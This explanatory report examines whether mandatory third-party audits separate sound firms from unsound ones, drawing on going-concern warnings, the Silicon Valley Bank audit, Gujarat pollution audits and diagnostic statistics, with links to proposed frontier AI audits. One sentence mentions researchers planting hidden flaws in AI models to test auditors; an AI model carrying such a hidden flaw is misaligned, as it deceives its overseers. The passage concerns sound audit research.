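# Do Mandatory Third-Party Audits Tell Sound Firms from Unsound Ones?

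## What is a mandatory audit supposed to reveal?

In a third-party audit, an outside body examines an organisation and states a conclusion on which others may rely. The audit is mandatory when the law requires it of every organisation in a defined class. For example, accounting firms examine the yearly accounts of companies that sell shares to the public, and outside assessors check imported food, medical devices and children's products for American regulators. Most people who read the conclusions want to know whether the firm is sound, which here means that it will not later fail or misbehave in the respect that the audit covers. Auditors often deny that it is their job to tell sound firms from unsound ones, and whether their conclusions help anyone do so is an empirical question.

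AI developers now face the same question. Outsiders cannot check much of what these companies say about the safety of their models, because the details are confidential and take expertise to interpret. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes auditors with deep access to non-public information. Illinois will require yearly audits of the largest developers from 2028 (Hunton, *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law*). Six companies have also promised the White House that they will hire auditors by 31 December 2026 (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, 2026). But David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, has dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience" (Eastland, *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*).

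### What an auditor does

The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *International Framework for Assurance Engagements* (2022) divides an assurance engagement, such as an audit, into five elements: a relationship between three parties, a subject matter, criteria, evidence and a report. *The five elements*, a guide from the English accountancy institute ICAEW, identifies the three parties as the auditor, the party responsible for the information, and the people who will use the report.

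Suppose a tyre wholesaler states that the stock in its warehouse is worth £2 million. The stock is the subject matter. The criteria are the accounting rules for valuing it, which determine, for instance, whether a tyre is recorded at what it cost or what it would sell for. The auditor gathers evidence by counting the tyres on a sample of racks, reading the invoices and comparing both with the ledger. The conclusion is a signed statement that the figure is, or is not, fair under those rules. Without criteria, two auditors could look at the same racks and disagree, and nobody could tell which was wrong. ICAEW wants criteria to be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. Completeness becomes important later in this report.

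Conclusions also differ in how much assurance they give. For past financial information, accountants use the word "audit" only for an examination that gives reasonable assurance, and call one that gives limited assurance, which is weaker, a "review". Even reasonable assurance is not a guarantee, since the auditor of the tyres, for example, did not count every tyre.

A mandatory third-party audit differs from a government inspection mostly in who examines the firm and what they can do about what they find. An inspector is an official whose agency can fine a firm or shut it down. ACUS, a US federal body that advises agencies on procedure, describes the usual division of labour with private assessors in its recommendations, *Agency Use of Third-Party Programs to Assess Regulatory Compliance* (2012). The assessors do technical work, while the agency keeps its legal authority and relies on their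 findings when it enforces the rules. Agencies use private assessors because the number of firms and products they oversee has grown faster than their budgets, and because the assessors can work in countries where the agency has no staff.

A product test is narrower than an audit. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US standards institute NIST, follows the international definitions, under which a test determines some characteristic of an object by a specified method. The test yields data, not a statement that the object meets the requirements. A laboratory can put a length of water pipe under pressure and record whether it holds. An auditor of the pipe-maker would read the records of many such tests, ask who ran them and what happened to the pipes that burst, and reach a conclusion about the factory. The result for one pipe can therefore serve as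 evidence in an audit of the organisation that will make future pipes.

A consultant might find the same faults in a firm's records as an auditor would, but the consultant's advice goes to the client, who is free to set it aside without telling anyone. ICAEW counts an examination as assurance only if it has at least one intended user besides the party responsible for the information. That user can be the firm's own board checking on its managers, but when the law requires an audit, the users normally include outsiders such as investors, customers or a regulator.

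The firm under examination usually chooses and pays the auditor. ACUS describes this as the general arrangement in American regulatory programmes, and Illinois has adopted it for AI developers. KPMG, one of the four biggest accounting firms, billed nearly $20 million for its 2022 audits of Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank and First Republic Bank, according to *This Industry Is a Joke* (2025), a report by the minority staff of the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. KPMG had audited Silicon Valley Bank for 28 years. The arrangement clearly creates a conflict of interest, but evidence is needed to show how much it affects auditors' verdicts.

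### Revealing, deterring, repairing

An audit can reveal which firms are unsound, deter misconduct, and lead firms to fix problems. People who argue for audits tend to treat these as one function, but an audit can do well at one and fail at the others.

A going-concern warning is meant to reveal a financial auditor's serious doubt about whether a company can stay in business over the coming year. The US audit regulator's model wording, in the PCAOB's *Consideration of an Entity's Ability to Continue as a Going Concern*, also includes reasons for the doubt, such as recurring losses. A supplier who reads such a warning learns something about this customer that isn't true of most customers.

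An audit can deter misconduct even if the auditor publishes no findings. A bookkeeper who knows that an outsider will compare the ledger with the bank statements in March has a reason not to steal in January. Brundage and colleagues make the same argument about AI developers, though they say only that developers "may" invest in safeguards earlier if they expect an independent review.

There is at least one case of outside testing leading to repairs. Brundage and colleagues cite tests that two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, ran on AI models before their release. The testers found safety problems, and the developers fixed them. These tests were not full audits, but the mechanism is the same.

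If auditors find a dangerous fault in every firm in an industry, every firm fixes it, and every auditor then signs a favourable verdict, the public is much safer. But the verdicts don't help a customer choose between the firms, because they are all alike. Conversely, a going-concern warning can be entirely justified and fix nothing. *Auditing Going Concern Uncertainty*, a review of research on these warnings by Geiger, Gold and Wallage, describes the common worry that the warning itself causes a firm's collapse, or at least speeds it up, by frightening customers and lenders.

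Auditors also know more than their verdicts reveal. They raise many problems privately with a firm's directors, which may get the problems fixed but tells outsiders nothing. Senate staff found that KPMG's team struggled to get documents about a "significant deficiency" in Signature Bank's handling of its investment securities. KPMG told the board that the bank had remedied its deficiencies by the end of the year. Outsiders saw only an opinion with no reservations, and the bank failed 11 days later.

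### Accurate, compliant, safe

Readers often mistake what a favourable audit verdict is about. The auditor may have concluded that the firm's statements are accurate, that the firm followed a standard (either an official one or a policy it wrote for itself), or that the firm is safe or financially viable. Only the last of these is a direct judgment of whether the firm is sound.

A product can comply with a standard and still be unsafe if the standard is incomplete. Carnahan and Phelps give the example of a coffee pot, whose electrical safety cannot be assured by a standard that covers the cord but not the heating element. Every pot could comply and every assessor could do honest work, and the pots could still catch fire. The danger is greater when a firm is audited against a policy it wrote for itself, because the firm decides what the policy covers.

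Brundage and colleagues define an audit as a systematic examination that gives assurance that stated information is accurate, that the organisation meets the applicable standards, or both. The definition does not list safety separately, but an audit can cover it if the developer's statements do. If a developer states that its model cannot help anyone build a weapon, the auditor must judge the model's safety to check that statement. But if the developer states only that it ran a certain test on a certain date, the auditor can confirm this without establishing whether the model could help someone build a weapon.

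Silicon Valley Bank is the best recent example of how a firm can have accurate accounts and still not be viable. The bank had put much of its depositors' money into long-term bonds. American accounting rules let a bank value a bond at roughly what it paid, regardless of the market price, if it intends and is able to hold the bond to maturity. A bond that cost $100 stays in the books at about $100 even if it would now sell for $75. If the bank sells some of these bonds early, it must mark the rest down to market value. Silicon Valley Bank had more than $200 billion in assets and had classified 46% of them this way. As interest rates rose through 2022, the market value of these bonds fell to about $15 billion below their value in the books.

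On 24 February 2023, the bank published its annual report with KPMG's opinion that the accounts presented its position fairly in all material respects. On 8 March, it sold the bonds it was free to sell and tried to raise emergency capital. Because 94% of its deposits were uninsured, customers had a strong reason to withdraw their money before others did. They took out $42 billion on 9 March and were due to take out another $100 billion on 10 March. Regulators closed the bank that day, 14 days after the opinion.

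The Senate staff took no position on whether KPMG had broken any auditing standard. Bloomberg Government's *KPMG's Work for Silicon Valley Bank Exposes Audit Limits* (2025) reports that KPMG stands by its audits, and an investment analyst told Bloomberg that the bank had set out its risks in the annual filing. The rules required the bonds to appear at cost, and they did. If KPMG applied the rules correctly, its opinion on the accounts was true on the day it signed, even though the bank collapsed two weeks later. KPMG's lead partner on the audit told the Senate staff that judging a client's "risky or even reckless business strategy" was not the firm's responsibility.

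That defence works for the accounts but less well for viability, because American auditors must consider whether there is substantial doubt about the company's survival for up to a year after the date of the accounts. KPMG went through 64 possible warning signs and initially decided that none of them applied. The Senate staff counted at least six that KPMG knew about and should have recognised. KPMG answered that the loss on the bonds would reverse over time and did not affect cash flows, though it conceded that it should have noted the steep fall in the bank's share price. The answer about the bonds is right for a bank that can hold them until the loss reverses, but it was in doubt whether this bank could. KPMG also pointed out that the banking regulators, who had their own inspectors and powers, had rated all three banks as unlikely to fail.

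The PCAOB's standard gives auditors a further defence. Under it, they have no duty to predict the future, and readers should not take the absence of a going-concern warning as assurance that the company will survive. Dan Goelzer, a former member of the PCAOB, told Bloomberg that nobody can read an audit opinion as a promise that a company is stable. Jim Cox, a law professor at Duke University, replied in effect that going-concern judgements are where accountants most conspicuously lack a spine. They disagree about what auditors owe the public, which is a separate issue from whether the absence of a warning is useful evidence. No disclaimer can settle that. If companies without a warning fail much less often than companies with one, the absence of a warning is informative despite the standard.

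### Misses, false alarms and the base rate

A clean verdict is one without a warning, qualification or finding of non-compliance, and a flag is a verdict with any of these. A clean verdict on a firm that proves unsound is a miss, and a flag on a firm that proves sound is a false alarm. Accounting researchers usually call the miss a type II error and the false alarm a type I error, but Geiger and colleagues point out that neither is strictly an error by the auditor. An auditor who expresses serious doubt about a company with even odds of survival has judged it well, whether or not the company survives.

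Misses lead to lawsuits and damage the auditor's reputation, while false alarms make clients more likely to switch auditors. An auditor can always reduce its misses by flagging more firms, but it will then raise more false alarms, so judging its accuracy requires both counts.

Whether an audit opinion counts as a miss depends on what "unsound" means. KPMG's three clean opinions on the banks were all misses if it means "collapsed within the year", but nobody has shown that any of them was a miss if it means "published false accounts". Anyone who makes a claim about how well audits work therefore has to say which outcome they mean.

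An auditor's accuracy has to be reported with the base rate, the share of unsound firms among all the firms audited. If five of 1,000 companies will fail this year, an auditor who passes all of them without opening a ledger will be right about 995, but the verdicts won't help a reader tell which companies are unsound. A capable auditor might flag four of the five failing companies and, by mistake, 50 healthy ones. That auditor would be wrong 51 times instead of five, and most of the flags would be false alarms. But a flagged company would be about 15 times as likely to fail as the average one, and only one of the 946 companies with clean verdicts would fail.

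Deterrence and repair distort such counts. If a flagged firm fixes the fault and survives, the flag is recorded as a false alarm, even though the auditor was right and the warning helped. A flag is also recorded as correct when the warning drives away a firm's lenders and the firm fails, even if it might otherwise have survived.

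## How can one measure whether a verdict carries information?

Suppose 1,000 firms must undergo an audit, and 20 of them are unsound, meaning here that they will collapse within a year. The auditor flags 10 of the unsound firms and 49 of the 980 sound ones. A year later, a researcher can sort all the firms into a table by whether they were flagged and whether they collapsed.

| | Unsound | Sound | All |
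|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | 10 | 49 | 59 |
| Clean verdict | 10 | 931 | 941 |
| All | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Most of the terms for describing such a table come from medical testing. Sensitivity is the share of unsound firms that the auditor flags, here 10 of 20, or 50%. Specificity is the share of sound firms that get a clean verdict, here 931 of 980, or 95%. The auditor therefore misses half of the unsound firms and wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones. Neither number is enough on its own, since an auditor could reach 100% sensitivity by flagging every firm, or 100% specificity by flagging none.

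### What a flag and a clean verdict are worth

The likelihood ratio combines the two numbers. Habibzadeh and Habibzadeh (2019), in *The likelihood ratio and its graphical representation*, explain it as how many times more likely a test result is in people with a disease than in people without it. The same definition works for firms:

likelihood ratio of a flag = sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity) = 50% ÷ 5% = 10

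likelihood ratio of a clean verdict = (1 − sensitivity) ÷ specificity = 50% ÷ 95% ≈ 0.53

An auditor who picked 59 firms at random would, on average, flag about 6% of both the unsound and the sound firms. The ratio of the two rates would be 1, so the flags would carry no information about which firms are unsound.

Someone deciding whether to do business with a flagged firm needs to know how likely it is to be unsound. Bayes' rule gives the answer, most simply in terms of odds:

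odds after the verdict = odds before the verdict × likelihood ratio

Before the audit, the odds that a firm is unsound are 20 to 980, or 1 to 49. A flag multiplies these odds by 10, giving 10 to 49, so 10 of every 59 flagged firms, or 17%, are unsound. A clean verdict multiplies the odds by 0.53 and lowers the risk from 2% to about 1.1%.

Five out of six flags are still wrong because the base rate is so low. Habibzadeh and Habibzadeh describe a blood-sugar test that is about as accurate as this auditor, with a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 95%. But 10% of the people in their example have diabetes, so a positive result is correct 57% of the time.

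According to *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research*, sensitivity and specificity are generally considered stable for a given test, whereas the share of positive results that are right varies with the base rate. Stable sensitivity and specificity are less safe to assume for auditors, who may become more cautious in a recession.

How useful a verdict is also depends on the decision being made. If a supplier demands cash in advance from any customer whose risk of collapse is above 10%, a flag changes how it treats a firm, but a clean verdict doesn't, because the risk is below 10% both before the audit (2%) and after it (1.1%). A lender who refuses any borrower with a risk above 1.5% would turn away all 1,000 firms without an audit, but with one would lend to the 941 that received clean verdicts.

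### One number for the whole set of verdicts

The AUC summarises how well the verdicts separate the two groups. If we pair an unsound firm with a sound one at random, there is a 47.5% chance (50% × 95%) that the auditor has flagged the unsound firm and passed the sound one, and a 2.5% chance (50% × 5%) of the reverse. In the other 50% of pairs, both firms have the same verdict, and these ties count half. The AUC is therefore 0.475 + 0.25 = 0.725. When the verdict is either pass or fail, the AUC always equals the average of sensitivity and specificity.

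The base rate does not affect the AUC, so researchers can use it to compare auditors in industries with very different failure rates. For the same reason, it is a poor guide to any particular decision. A second auditor who flags only 10 of the 1,000 firms, all of them unsound, would have an AUC of 0.75, barely above the first auditor's 0.725, even though most of the first auditor's flags are mistaken. *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026) argues that the measure has no coherent use in choosing treatments, because a doctor needs the probability of illness given the result. That seems right about decisions, but the AUC still helps to show whether one method ranks firms better than another.

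The AUC is also lower for flags that auditors seldom raise. *Limitations of Only Reporting the Odds Ratio* (Chatterjee, Woodruff and colleagues, 2021) compares two invented warning signs that have equally strong associations with a disease. When half of the patients have the sign, the AUC is 0.70. When only about one in 20 has it, the AUC is 0.54, close to guessing, because most of the sick patients don't have the sign.

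Chatterjee and colleagues also found that a yes-or-no measure discards information. Among real Covid patients, age in years predicted death with an AUC of 0.78, while splitting patients at age 65 reduced the AUC to 0.71. An auditor who passes both an excellent firm and a borderline one discards information in the same way.

### What the verdict adds to public information

A flag can have a likelihood ratio of 10 and still give an informed reader no new information. Suppose that 118 of the 1,000 firms have published heavy losses, including all 20 unsound firms, and that the auditor tosses a coin to decide whether to flag each of the 118. On average, this produces the table above, with flags on 10 of the 20 unsound firms and on 49 of the 98 sound firms with losses. But 17% of the flagged firms are unsound, the same share as among all firms with heavy losses, so the flags don't help anyone who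 has already read the accounts.

Researchers measure a verdict's incremental predictive power by building a statistical model that predicts failure from public data, adding the auditors' verdicts, and seeing whether the predictions improve. Gutiérrez, Krupa and colleagues apply this test to going-concern warnings in *Do going concern opinions provide incremental information to predict corporate defaults?* The test is demanding and in one respect unfair to auditors. The public accounts are themselves audited, so the model may predict well partly because auditors have made the figures reliable. A verdict that adds nothing to the model can still help a small supplier who has no such model.

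### The limit set by the pass rate

Sometimes the pass rate alone is enough to prove that auditors miss many unsound firms. Even if every flag lands on an unsound firm, the auditors cannot catch more unsound firms than they flag. Hence:

share of unsound firms that pass ≥ 1 − (share of all firms flagged ÷ base rate)

If 99% of firms pass and 2% are unsound, at least 1 − (1% ÷ 2%), or half, of the unsound firms pass. In a group of 1,000 firms, auditors flag 10 while 20 are unsound, so they miss at least 10 unsound firms however skilled they are. This limit matters only when auditors flag fewer firms than are unsound. When they flag more, some of the flags must be false alarms. For example, if they flag 59 firms and 20 are unsound, at least 39 of the flags are false alarms.

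*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) gives a real case from Gujarat, India. Under the ordinary audit system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particulates in the air, but independent measurements found that 59% exceeded it. Since the auditors reported only 7% of plants as over the limit, they must have passed at least 52 of every 59 plants that exceeded it, or 88%.

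The base rate in this calculation has to come from outside the audit system. A regulator who knows only that 99% of firms pass cannot tell whether the auditors are lax or most firms are sound.

### Finding out which firms are unsound

The most direct research design matches verdicts to later outcomes. Hardies, Vandenhaute and Breesch (2018), in *An Analysis of Auditors' Going-Concern Reporting Accuracy in Private Firms*, started with 1,375 Belgian firms that ceased to exist within a year of the date of their accounts, and identified which auditors had failed to warn of the failure. A sample of failed firms shows how often auditors warned about firms that failed (sensitivity), but not how often they gave no warning about firms that survived (specificity), so an auditor can do well in it by warning more clients. Hardies and colleagues therefore checked separately whether auditors with fewer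 misses raised more false alarms. Matching verdicts to outcomes works best when the outcome becomes public whatever the auditor concluded, as bankruptcy usually does. It cannot show whether an auditor who missed a failure was careless, dishonest or unlucky.

A back-check tests an auditor's readings by repeating them, without waiting for a failure. In Gujarat, technical agencies visited plants unannounced and measured the same pollutants at the same places as the auditors had, usually within a couple of weeks. Pollution varies from day to day, so a mismatch at one plant proves little. But honest errors should roughly cancel out over many plants, so chance is a poor explanation if the auditors' readings are consistently lower. Back-checks suit things that someone can measure twice, such as smoke from a chimney, but are less useful for forecasts, such as whether a company will survive the year.

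In a duplicate audit, two auditors examine the same firm without seeing each other's work. If they disagree about a matter of fact, one of them must be wrong, so their average error rate is at least half their disagreement rate. Two auditors who were each as accurate as the one in the table, and who made their mistakes independently, would disagree about roughly 103 of the 1,000 firms. A researcher could conclude that they make at least 51 or 52 mistakes each on average, not far below the true figure of 59. But if both had learned to overlook the same faults, they would never disagree and the researcher would find no mistakes, so agreement is weak evidence of accuracy.

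Duplicate verdicts are better at exposing bias. Duflo and colleagues cite Strobl and Xia, who compared two credit-rating agencies that rated the same companies. The companies paid one agency and investors paid the other. Their ratings differed more where the agency paid by the companies plausibly had more business at stake.

Researchers can sometimes find signs of false reporting in the auditors' own figures, if unusually many fall just under a legal limit. In Gujarat, auditors reported particulate levels between 75% and 100% of the limit for 73% of plants. Such a cluster could be real if plants clean up only as far as the law requires, or if the regulator set the limit at a level that most plants can just meet. Back-checks by independent measurement would then show the same cluster, but only 19% of them fell in that range. Without the back-checks, the cluster would only have been grounds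 for suspicion. A smooth spread of figures doesn't prove honesty either, since an auditor who invents readings can invent varied ones.

When a law changes, researchers can compare verdicts from before and after. Hardies and colleagues report that Belgium introduced stricter rules for going-concern warnings in 2000, and that an earlier study by Carcello and colleagues found fewer misses and more false alarms afterwards. Such a change can make one verdict more informative and the other less. Suppose that, after a new rule, the auditor in the table flags 14 of the 20 unsound firms and 98 of the 980 sound ones. The likelihood ratio of a flag falls from 10 to 7, which makes a flag weaker evidence that a firm is unsound. The likelihood ratio of a clean verdict falls from 0.53 to 0.33, which makes it stronger evidence that a firm is sound. The AUC rises from 0.725 to 0.80, but whether readers are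 better off depends on which verdict they act on. The economy may also have changed in the same year, so researchers need a comparison group that the law did not affect.

Companies often change auditors for reasons connected with their own troubles, which makes ordinary changes hard to interpret. When an audit firm collapses, however, all its clients have to find a new auditor at once. Suppose that misconduct comes to light at 3% of these firms and at 1% of comparable firms that kept their auditors. If misconduct was equally common in both groups beforehand, and if the new scrutiny exposed all of it, then:

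share of misconduct that normally comes to light = 1% ÷ 3% = one third

If the new scrutiny missed some misconduct, the true share detected is lower still. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, used the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen in this way and also arrived at about a third. But journalists and short-sellers were examining Andersen's former clients too, so the method measures the share of fraud that everyone together normally finds, not the share that auditors find.

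In a planted-fault test, the organisers know the right answer because they put the fault there. They might slip 20 false invoices into one set of books, leave another set alone, and give both to auditors who don't know which is which. The first set shows how well the auditors detect faults, and the second shows how often they raise false alarms. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by Rahman to build such tests into an auditor's contract. The client would secretly change something at random and see whether the auditor reports it. AI researchers have run planted-fault tests on models they deliberately trained to have a hidden flaw. No other design makes the right answer so certain, but the results are hard to apply elsewhere. Planted faults may be easier to find than real ones, and auditors who suspect a test may work harder than they would for a paying client they don't want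 to lose.

### Failures that are rare or hidden

All the percentages for unsound firms in the table are based on 20 firms. If an auditor catches 10 of the 20, the 95% confidence interval for its true sensitivity runs from about 27% to 73%. Halving the width of that interval would take about four times as many unsound firms, which means auditing 4,000 firms or waiting four years. If the researcher waits, the rules and the auditors may change.

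Undiscovered misconduct is a different problem, because the researcher will count the firm as sound. This has little effect on the sensitivity or the likelihood ratio if discovery is unrelated to the verdict. Suppose that only half of the unsound firms in each row of the table are discovered. The researcher then counts 5 unsound firms with a flag and 5 without, so the sensitivity is still 50%, and the likelihood ratio of a flag falls only from 10 to about 9. However, the share of flagged firms known to be unsound halves, from 17% to 8.5%.

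But whether an unsound firm is discovered usually does depend on the verdict, because a flag attracts inspectors, reporters and lawyers. If all 10 of the flagged unsound firms come to light, but only 2 of the 10 unsound firms with clean verdicts do, the auditor seems to have caught 10 of 12, or 83%, instead of 10 of 20. Medical researchers call this verification bias. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives an example in which doctors screen 500 patients for cancer. They biopsy 75 of the 100 patients with abnormal scans and find cancer in 50, but biopsy only 40 of the 400 with normal scans and find it in 5. Among the patients with biopsies, the scan seems to have caught 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. Correcting for the patients without biopsies lowers the figure to 57%.

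Checking every firm doesn't solve the problem if the checks differ in quality. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* warns that using a better check for positive results than for negative ones inflates both sensitivity and specificity. A researcher would make this mistake by using forensic investigations to check the flagged firms and a newspaper search to check the others.

In the extreme case, an outcome enters the records only because of an audit. If the official list of violators consists of the firms that auditors reported, then auditors flagged every violator on it, and their measured sensitivity is 100% by construction.

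The obvious remedy is to investigate a random sample of the firms with clean verdicts, but the results are unstable because so few of these firms are unsound. Suppose a researcher investigates 100 of the 941 such firms in the table, 10 of which are unsound. Finding one unsound firm in the sample gives an estimated sensitivity of 52%, which is close to the true value, but finding two gives 35%. The researcher also has about a one in three chance of finding none, in which case the auditor appears to have caught every unsound firm. Cronin and Vickers found the same instability with 5,000 simulated patients, about 10% of whom had their results checked. The true AUC was 0.75, but the corrected estimates from five runs ranged from 0.55 to 0.85.

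### Failures that the flag prevents

When a flagged firm fixes its fault and survives, the correct flag looks like a false alarm. Suppose that 6 of the 10 flagged unsound firms do this. A researcher would then count 14 unsound firms, 4 of them flagged. The apparent sensitivity falls from 50% to 29%, the likelihood ratio of a flag from 10 to about 5, and the share of flags that seem right from 17% to 7%. If all 10 firms fix their faults and survive, every flag looks like a false alarm and the AUC drops to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing.

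The error can also make an audit look more accurate because it did harm. Suppose that nobody repairs anything, but the flags frighten lenders so much that 5 of the 49 flagged sound firms collapse as well. The auditor now seems to have caught 15 of 25 unsound firms, and the AUC rises from 0.725 to about 0.78.

Doctors face the same problem with models that predict which patients will deteriorate. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, describe a model that warns of a dangerous fall in blood pressure. If the staff give fluids in time, the pressure holds and the warning looks mistaken, so the models that lead to the best treatment may appear the least accurate. van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, proved a sharper result for a simplified case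 with two groups of patients. If nobody received a treatment before and doctors now give it to the higher-risk group, a fall in the AUC means the treatment helped and a rise means it did harm.

A researcher can avoid much of this by looking for the fault itself rather than the later failure. If a factory replaces its boiler after an auditor flags it, an engineer can examine the old one for cracks. Back-checks and planted-fault tests have this advantage too, provided the measurement comes before the repair.

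When only later outcomes are available, the cleanest method would be to withhold some warnings at random. Balcarcel and colleagues recommend similar randomised trials for hospital models, though they concede such trials are costly and sometimes unethical. In mandatory audits, withholding a warning about a dangerous fault would often also be illegal. The alternative is to estimate statistically what would have happened without the repairs, which requires knowing every important difference between the firms that made repairs and those that did not.

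*Predictive risk modeling for child maltreatment detection and enhanced decision-making* studies a risk score for Danish children. It separates cases in which social workers intervened within four months from those in which they did not, and compares the scores with the children's other later outcomes, such as crime, poor health and absence from school. Someone studying factory audits could similarly check whether factories that repaired their fire exits after being flagged later had more machinery injuries. This would work only if firms that neglect one danger tend to neglect others.

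## Do financial auditors warn about companies that later collapse?

The going-concern warning is the easiest audit verdict to test against later events, because listed American companies must disclose these warnings in their annual filings and bankruptcies are also public. Geiger and colleagues collected 172 studies of the warnings, nearly all from 2012 to 2019. Below, an unsound company is one that goes bankrupt, unless a study uses a different outcome, and a flag is a going-concern warning.

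### The American record

*Do forecasts of bankruptcy cause bankruptcy?* (Papakostas, Hahn and colleagues, 2021) uses 20,773 observations from 2000 to 2014, each covering one publicly traded American company in one year. Its totals are enough to fill in the whole table.

| | Bankrupt within a year | Not bankrupt | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 282 | 1,253 | 1,535 |
| No warning | 240 | 18,998 | 19,238 |
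| All | 522 | 20,251 | 20,773 |

Auditors warned about 54% of the companies that went bankrupt and about 6% of those that did not. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 8.7 for a warning and about 0.49 for a clean verdict, and the AUC is 0.74. A company with a warning had an 18% chance of going bankrupt within the year, compared with 1.2% for a company without one. If the auditors had issued the same number of warnings at random, they would have warned about 39 or so of the bankrupt companies instead of 282.

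So the warnings are quite informative, even though auditors missed 46% of the bankruptcies and 82% of their warnings were false alarms. Both figures are typical. A 2013 review by Carson, Fargher and colleagues found that 40% to 50% of bankrupt American companies had received no warning, and 80% to 90% of companies that received one did not fail in the following year.

Most of the false alarms probably don't come from companies that struggle for years and receive repeated warnings. *Are going-concern issues disclosed in audit reports associated with subsequent bankruptcy?* (2020) looks only at first warnings. Of 2,921 American companies that received one between 1999 and 2015, 16.8% were bankrupt within a year, which is no higher than the figure for all warnings.

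The same study shows that readers can learn more from the text of a warning than from the fact that one was issued. Auditors cited poor profitability in 81% of the warnings and a shortage of cash in 56%. Among clients of the largest audit firms, companies whose warning mentioned profitability were more likely to go bankrupt, after allowing for their size and estimated risk. Among clients of smaller audit firms, bankruptcy was more likely when the warning mentioned a cash shortage or debts the company might be unable to pay.

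Auditors also become more or less willing to warn as their own risks change. After Congress made it harder to sue them in 1995, a smaller share of bankrupt companies had received a warning beforehand. The share rose again after the energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001, which led to the collapse of its auditor, Arthur Andersen. How often auditors miss a coming bankruptcy therefore depends partly on how much they fear a lawsuit or a scandal, so a figure from one decade may not hold in the next.

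### Doubt is not a forecast

Auditors usually reply to figures like these that their job is to say whether there is substantial doubt about a client's survival, not to predict whether the client will survive.

The American numbers support this reply, at least for false alarms. If auditors warned only when they thought a company was more likely than not to fail, over half of the companies with warnings should have gone bankrupt. Only 18% did, so auditors evidently warn at a much lower level of risk, as the word "doubt" suggests they should.

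The number of misses can't show that auditors were careless. If an auditor correctly believed that each client without a warning had a one in 80 chance of going bankrupt, the auditor should have expected about 240 bankruptcies among 19,238 such clients, which is what happened. Better evidence of carelessness would be a group of companies that received no warning although anybody could see that they were in serious trouble.

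The absence of a warning is still useful to a reader, whatever auditors intend. On average, American companies had a 2.5% risk of bankruptcy, but those that received no warning had a 1.2% risk.

### What warnings add to public data

A supplier with a good statistical model may already know most of what the auditor knows. Using data from 1996 to 2015, Gutiérrez and colleagues found that auditors' warnings alone predicted default about as well as a model that used financial ratios, such as debts relative to assets. This is a better result for auditors than it sounds, because they can only give a yes or no, while the model gives each company a graded score.

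The two methods didn't always pick the same companies. When Gutiérrez and colleagues added warnings to a model that already contained financial ratios and market data, the number of defaults it correctly predicted rose by 4.4% (from 500 to 522, for example). They say this came "without increasing Type II errors", by which they almost certainly mean false alarms. Most accounting researchers use the term for missed defaults, but a model that catches more defaults automatically misses fewer, so there would be no reason to mention it.

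An earlier version of the study, *How useful are auditors' going concern opinions as predictors of default?* (2017), used a broader model with accounting, market and economic data. Again the warnings and the model were about equally accurate, and combining them improved predictions by a small but statistically significant amount. The warnings also predicted default better than changes in credit ratings did. *A Cross-Country Examination of Auditor Reporting for Going-Concern Uncertainty* found that across 17 countries, warnings and models were also similarly accurate on average and worked better together.

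Auditors have information that a model lacks, because they read confidential documents and talk to managers. They might learn in February that a bank has refused to renew a loan due in June. But a model weighs the same figures in the same way for every company, and fear of losing a client can't affect its results. Auditors and ordinary models may both neglect some public information, such as social media posts. *#Fail* used deep learning to measure how gloomy posts about a company were, and found that gloom strongly predicted failure even after allowing for the company's estimated risk of default and for short-selling of its shares. The link was strongest among small companies, which tend to fail more often and disclose less.

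These results suggest that auditors should have warned about some visibly troubled companies, because the models caught defaults that the auditors didn't. But even a perfectly informed auditor has to give the same clean verdict to a company with a 1% risk and one with an 8% risk if both fall short of substantial doubt, so a graded score could add information even when no one has made a mistake. The 2017 version's advice that auditors routinely run such models when they consider a warning makes sense whether or not the auditors made mistakes.

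### A British sample of failures

The best-known evidence from Britain comes from the Audit Reform Lab, a think tank at the University of Sheffield. *Reward for failure* (Brackley, Jabbour and Ji, 2024) examined the 250 largest publicly traded companies that collapsed between 2010 and 2022. Only about one in four had received a going-concern warning in the year before they collapsed. Among the four biggest audit firms, KPMG had issued warnings for 38% of its collapsed clients, Deloitte for 36%, PwC for 23% and EY for 20%. Smaller audit firms had issued them for 17%.

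Some of the companies had behaved as if nothing was wrong. In their last accounts, 38 of the 250 declared a dividend, though 10 of the 38 had made a loss. Two of those 10, Entu and Utilitywise, also owed more than they owned.

The Lab concluded that auditors "are failing to perform their core function". Its sample can't establish that, because it contains no companies that survived. If British auditors also warned about 25% of the survivors, their warnings would be worthless, with a likelihood ratio of 1. But the sample is equally consistent with their having warned about only 3% of the survivors, which would put the ratio above 8, close to the American figure.

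The ranking of audit firms has the same weakness. If KPMG had warned about 4% of its surviving clients and EY about 2%, their warnings would have likelihood ratios of 9.5 and 10. A warning from EY would then be slightly stronger evidence of collapse, and KPMG's higher rate would only reflect its greater readiness to warn. The gap between KPMG's 38% and EY's 20% could also owe something to chance. If each of the five groups had audited 50 of the collapsed companies, that gap would be only just larger than luck could plausibly produce.

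A sample of failures still puts an upper limit on how informative a clean verdict can be. Auditors of large listed companies in Britain missed 75% of the failures, so even if they had passed every survivor, a clean verdict would have had a likelihood ratio of 0.75, lowering the odds of collapse by a quarter. Any false alarms would have made the reduction smaller. In the American data, a clean verdict halved the odds. The two studies define failure differently, so this gap doesn't establish that British auditors are worse, but a British investor in those years had little reason to take comfort from a clean verdict.

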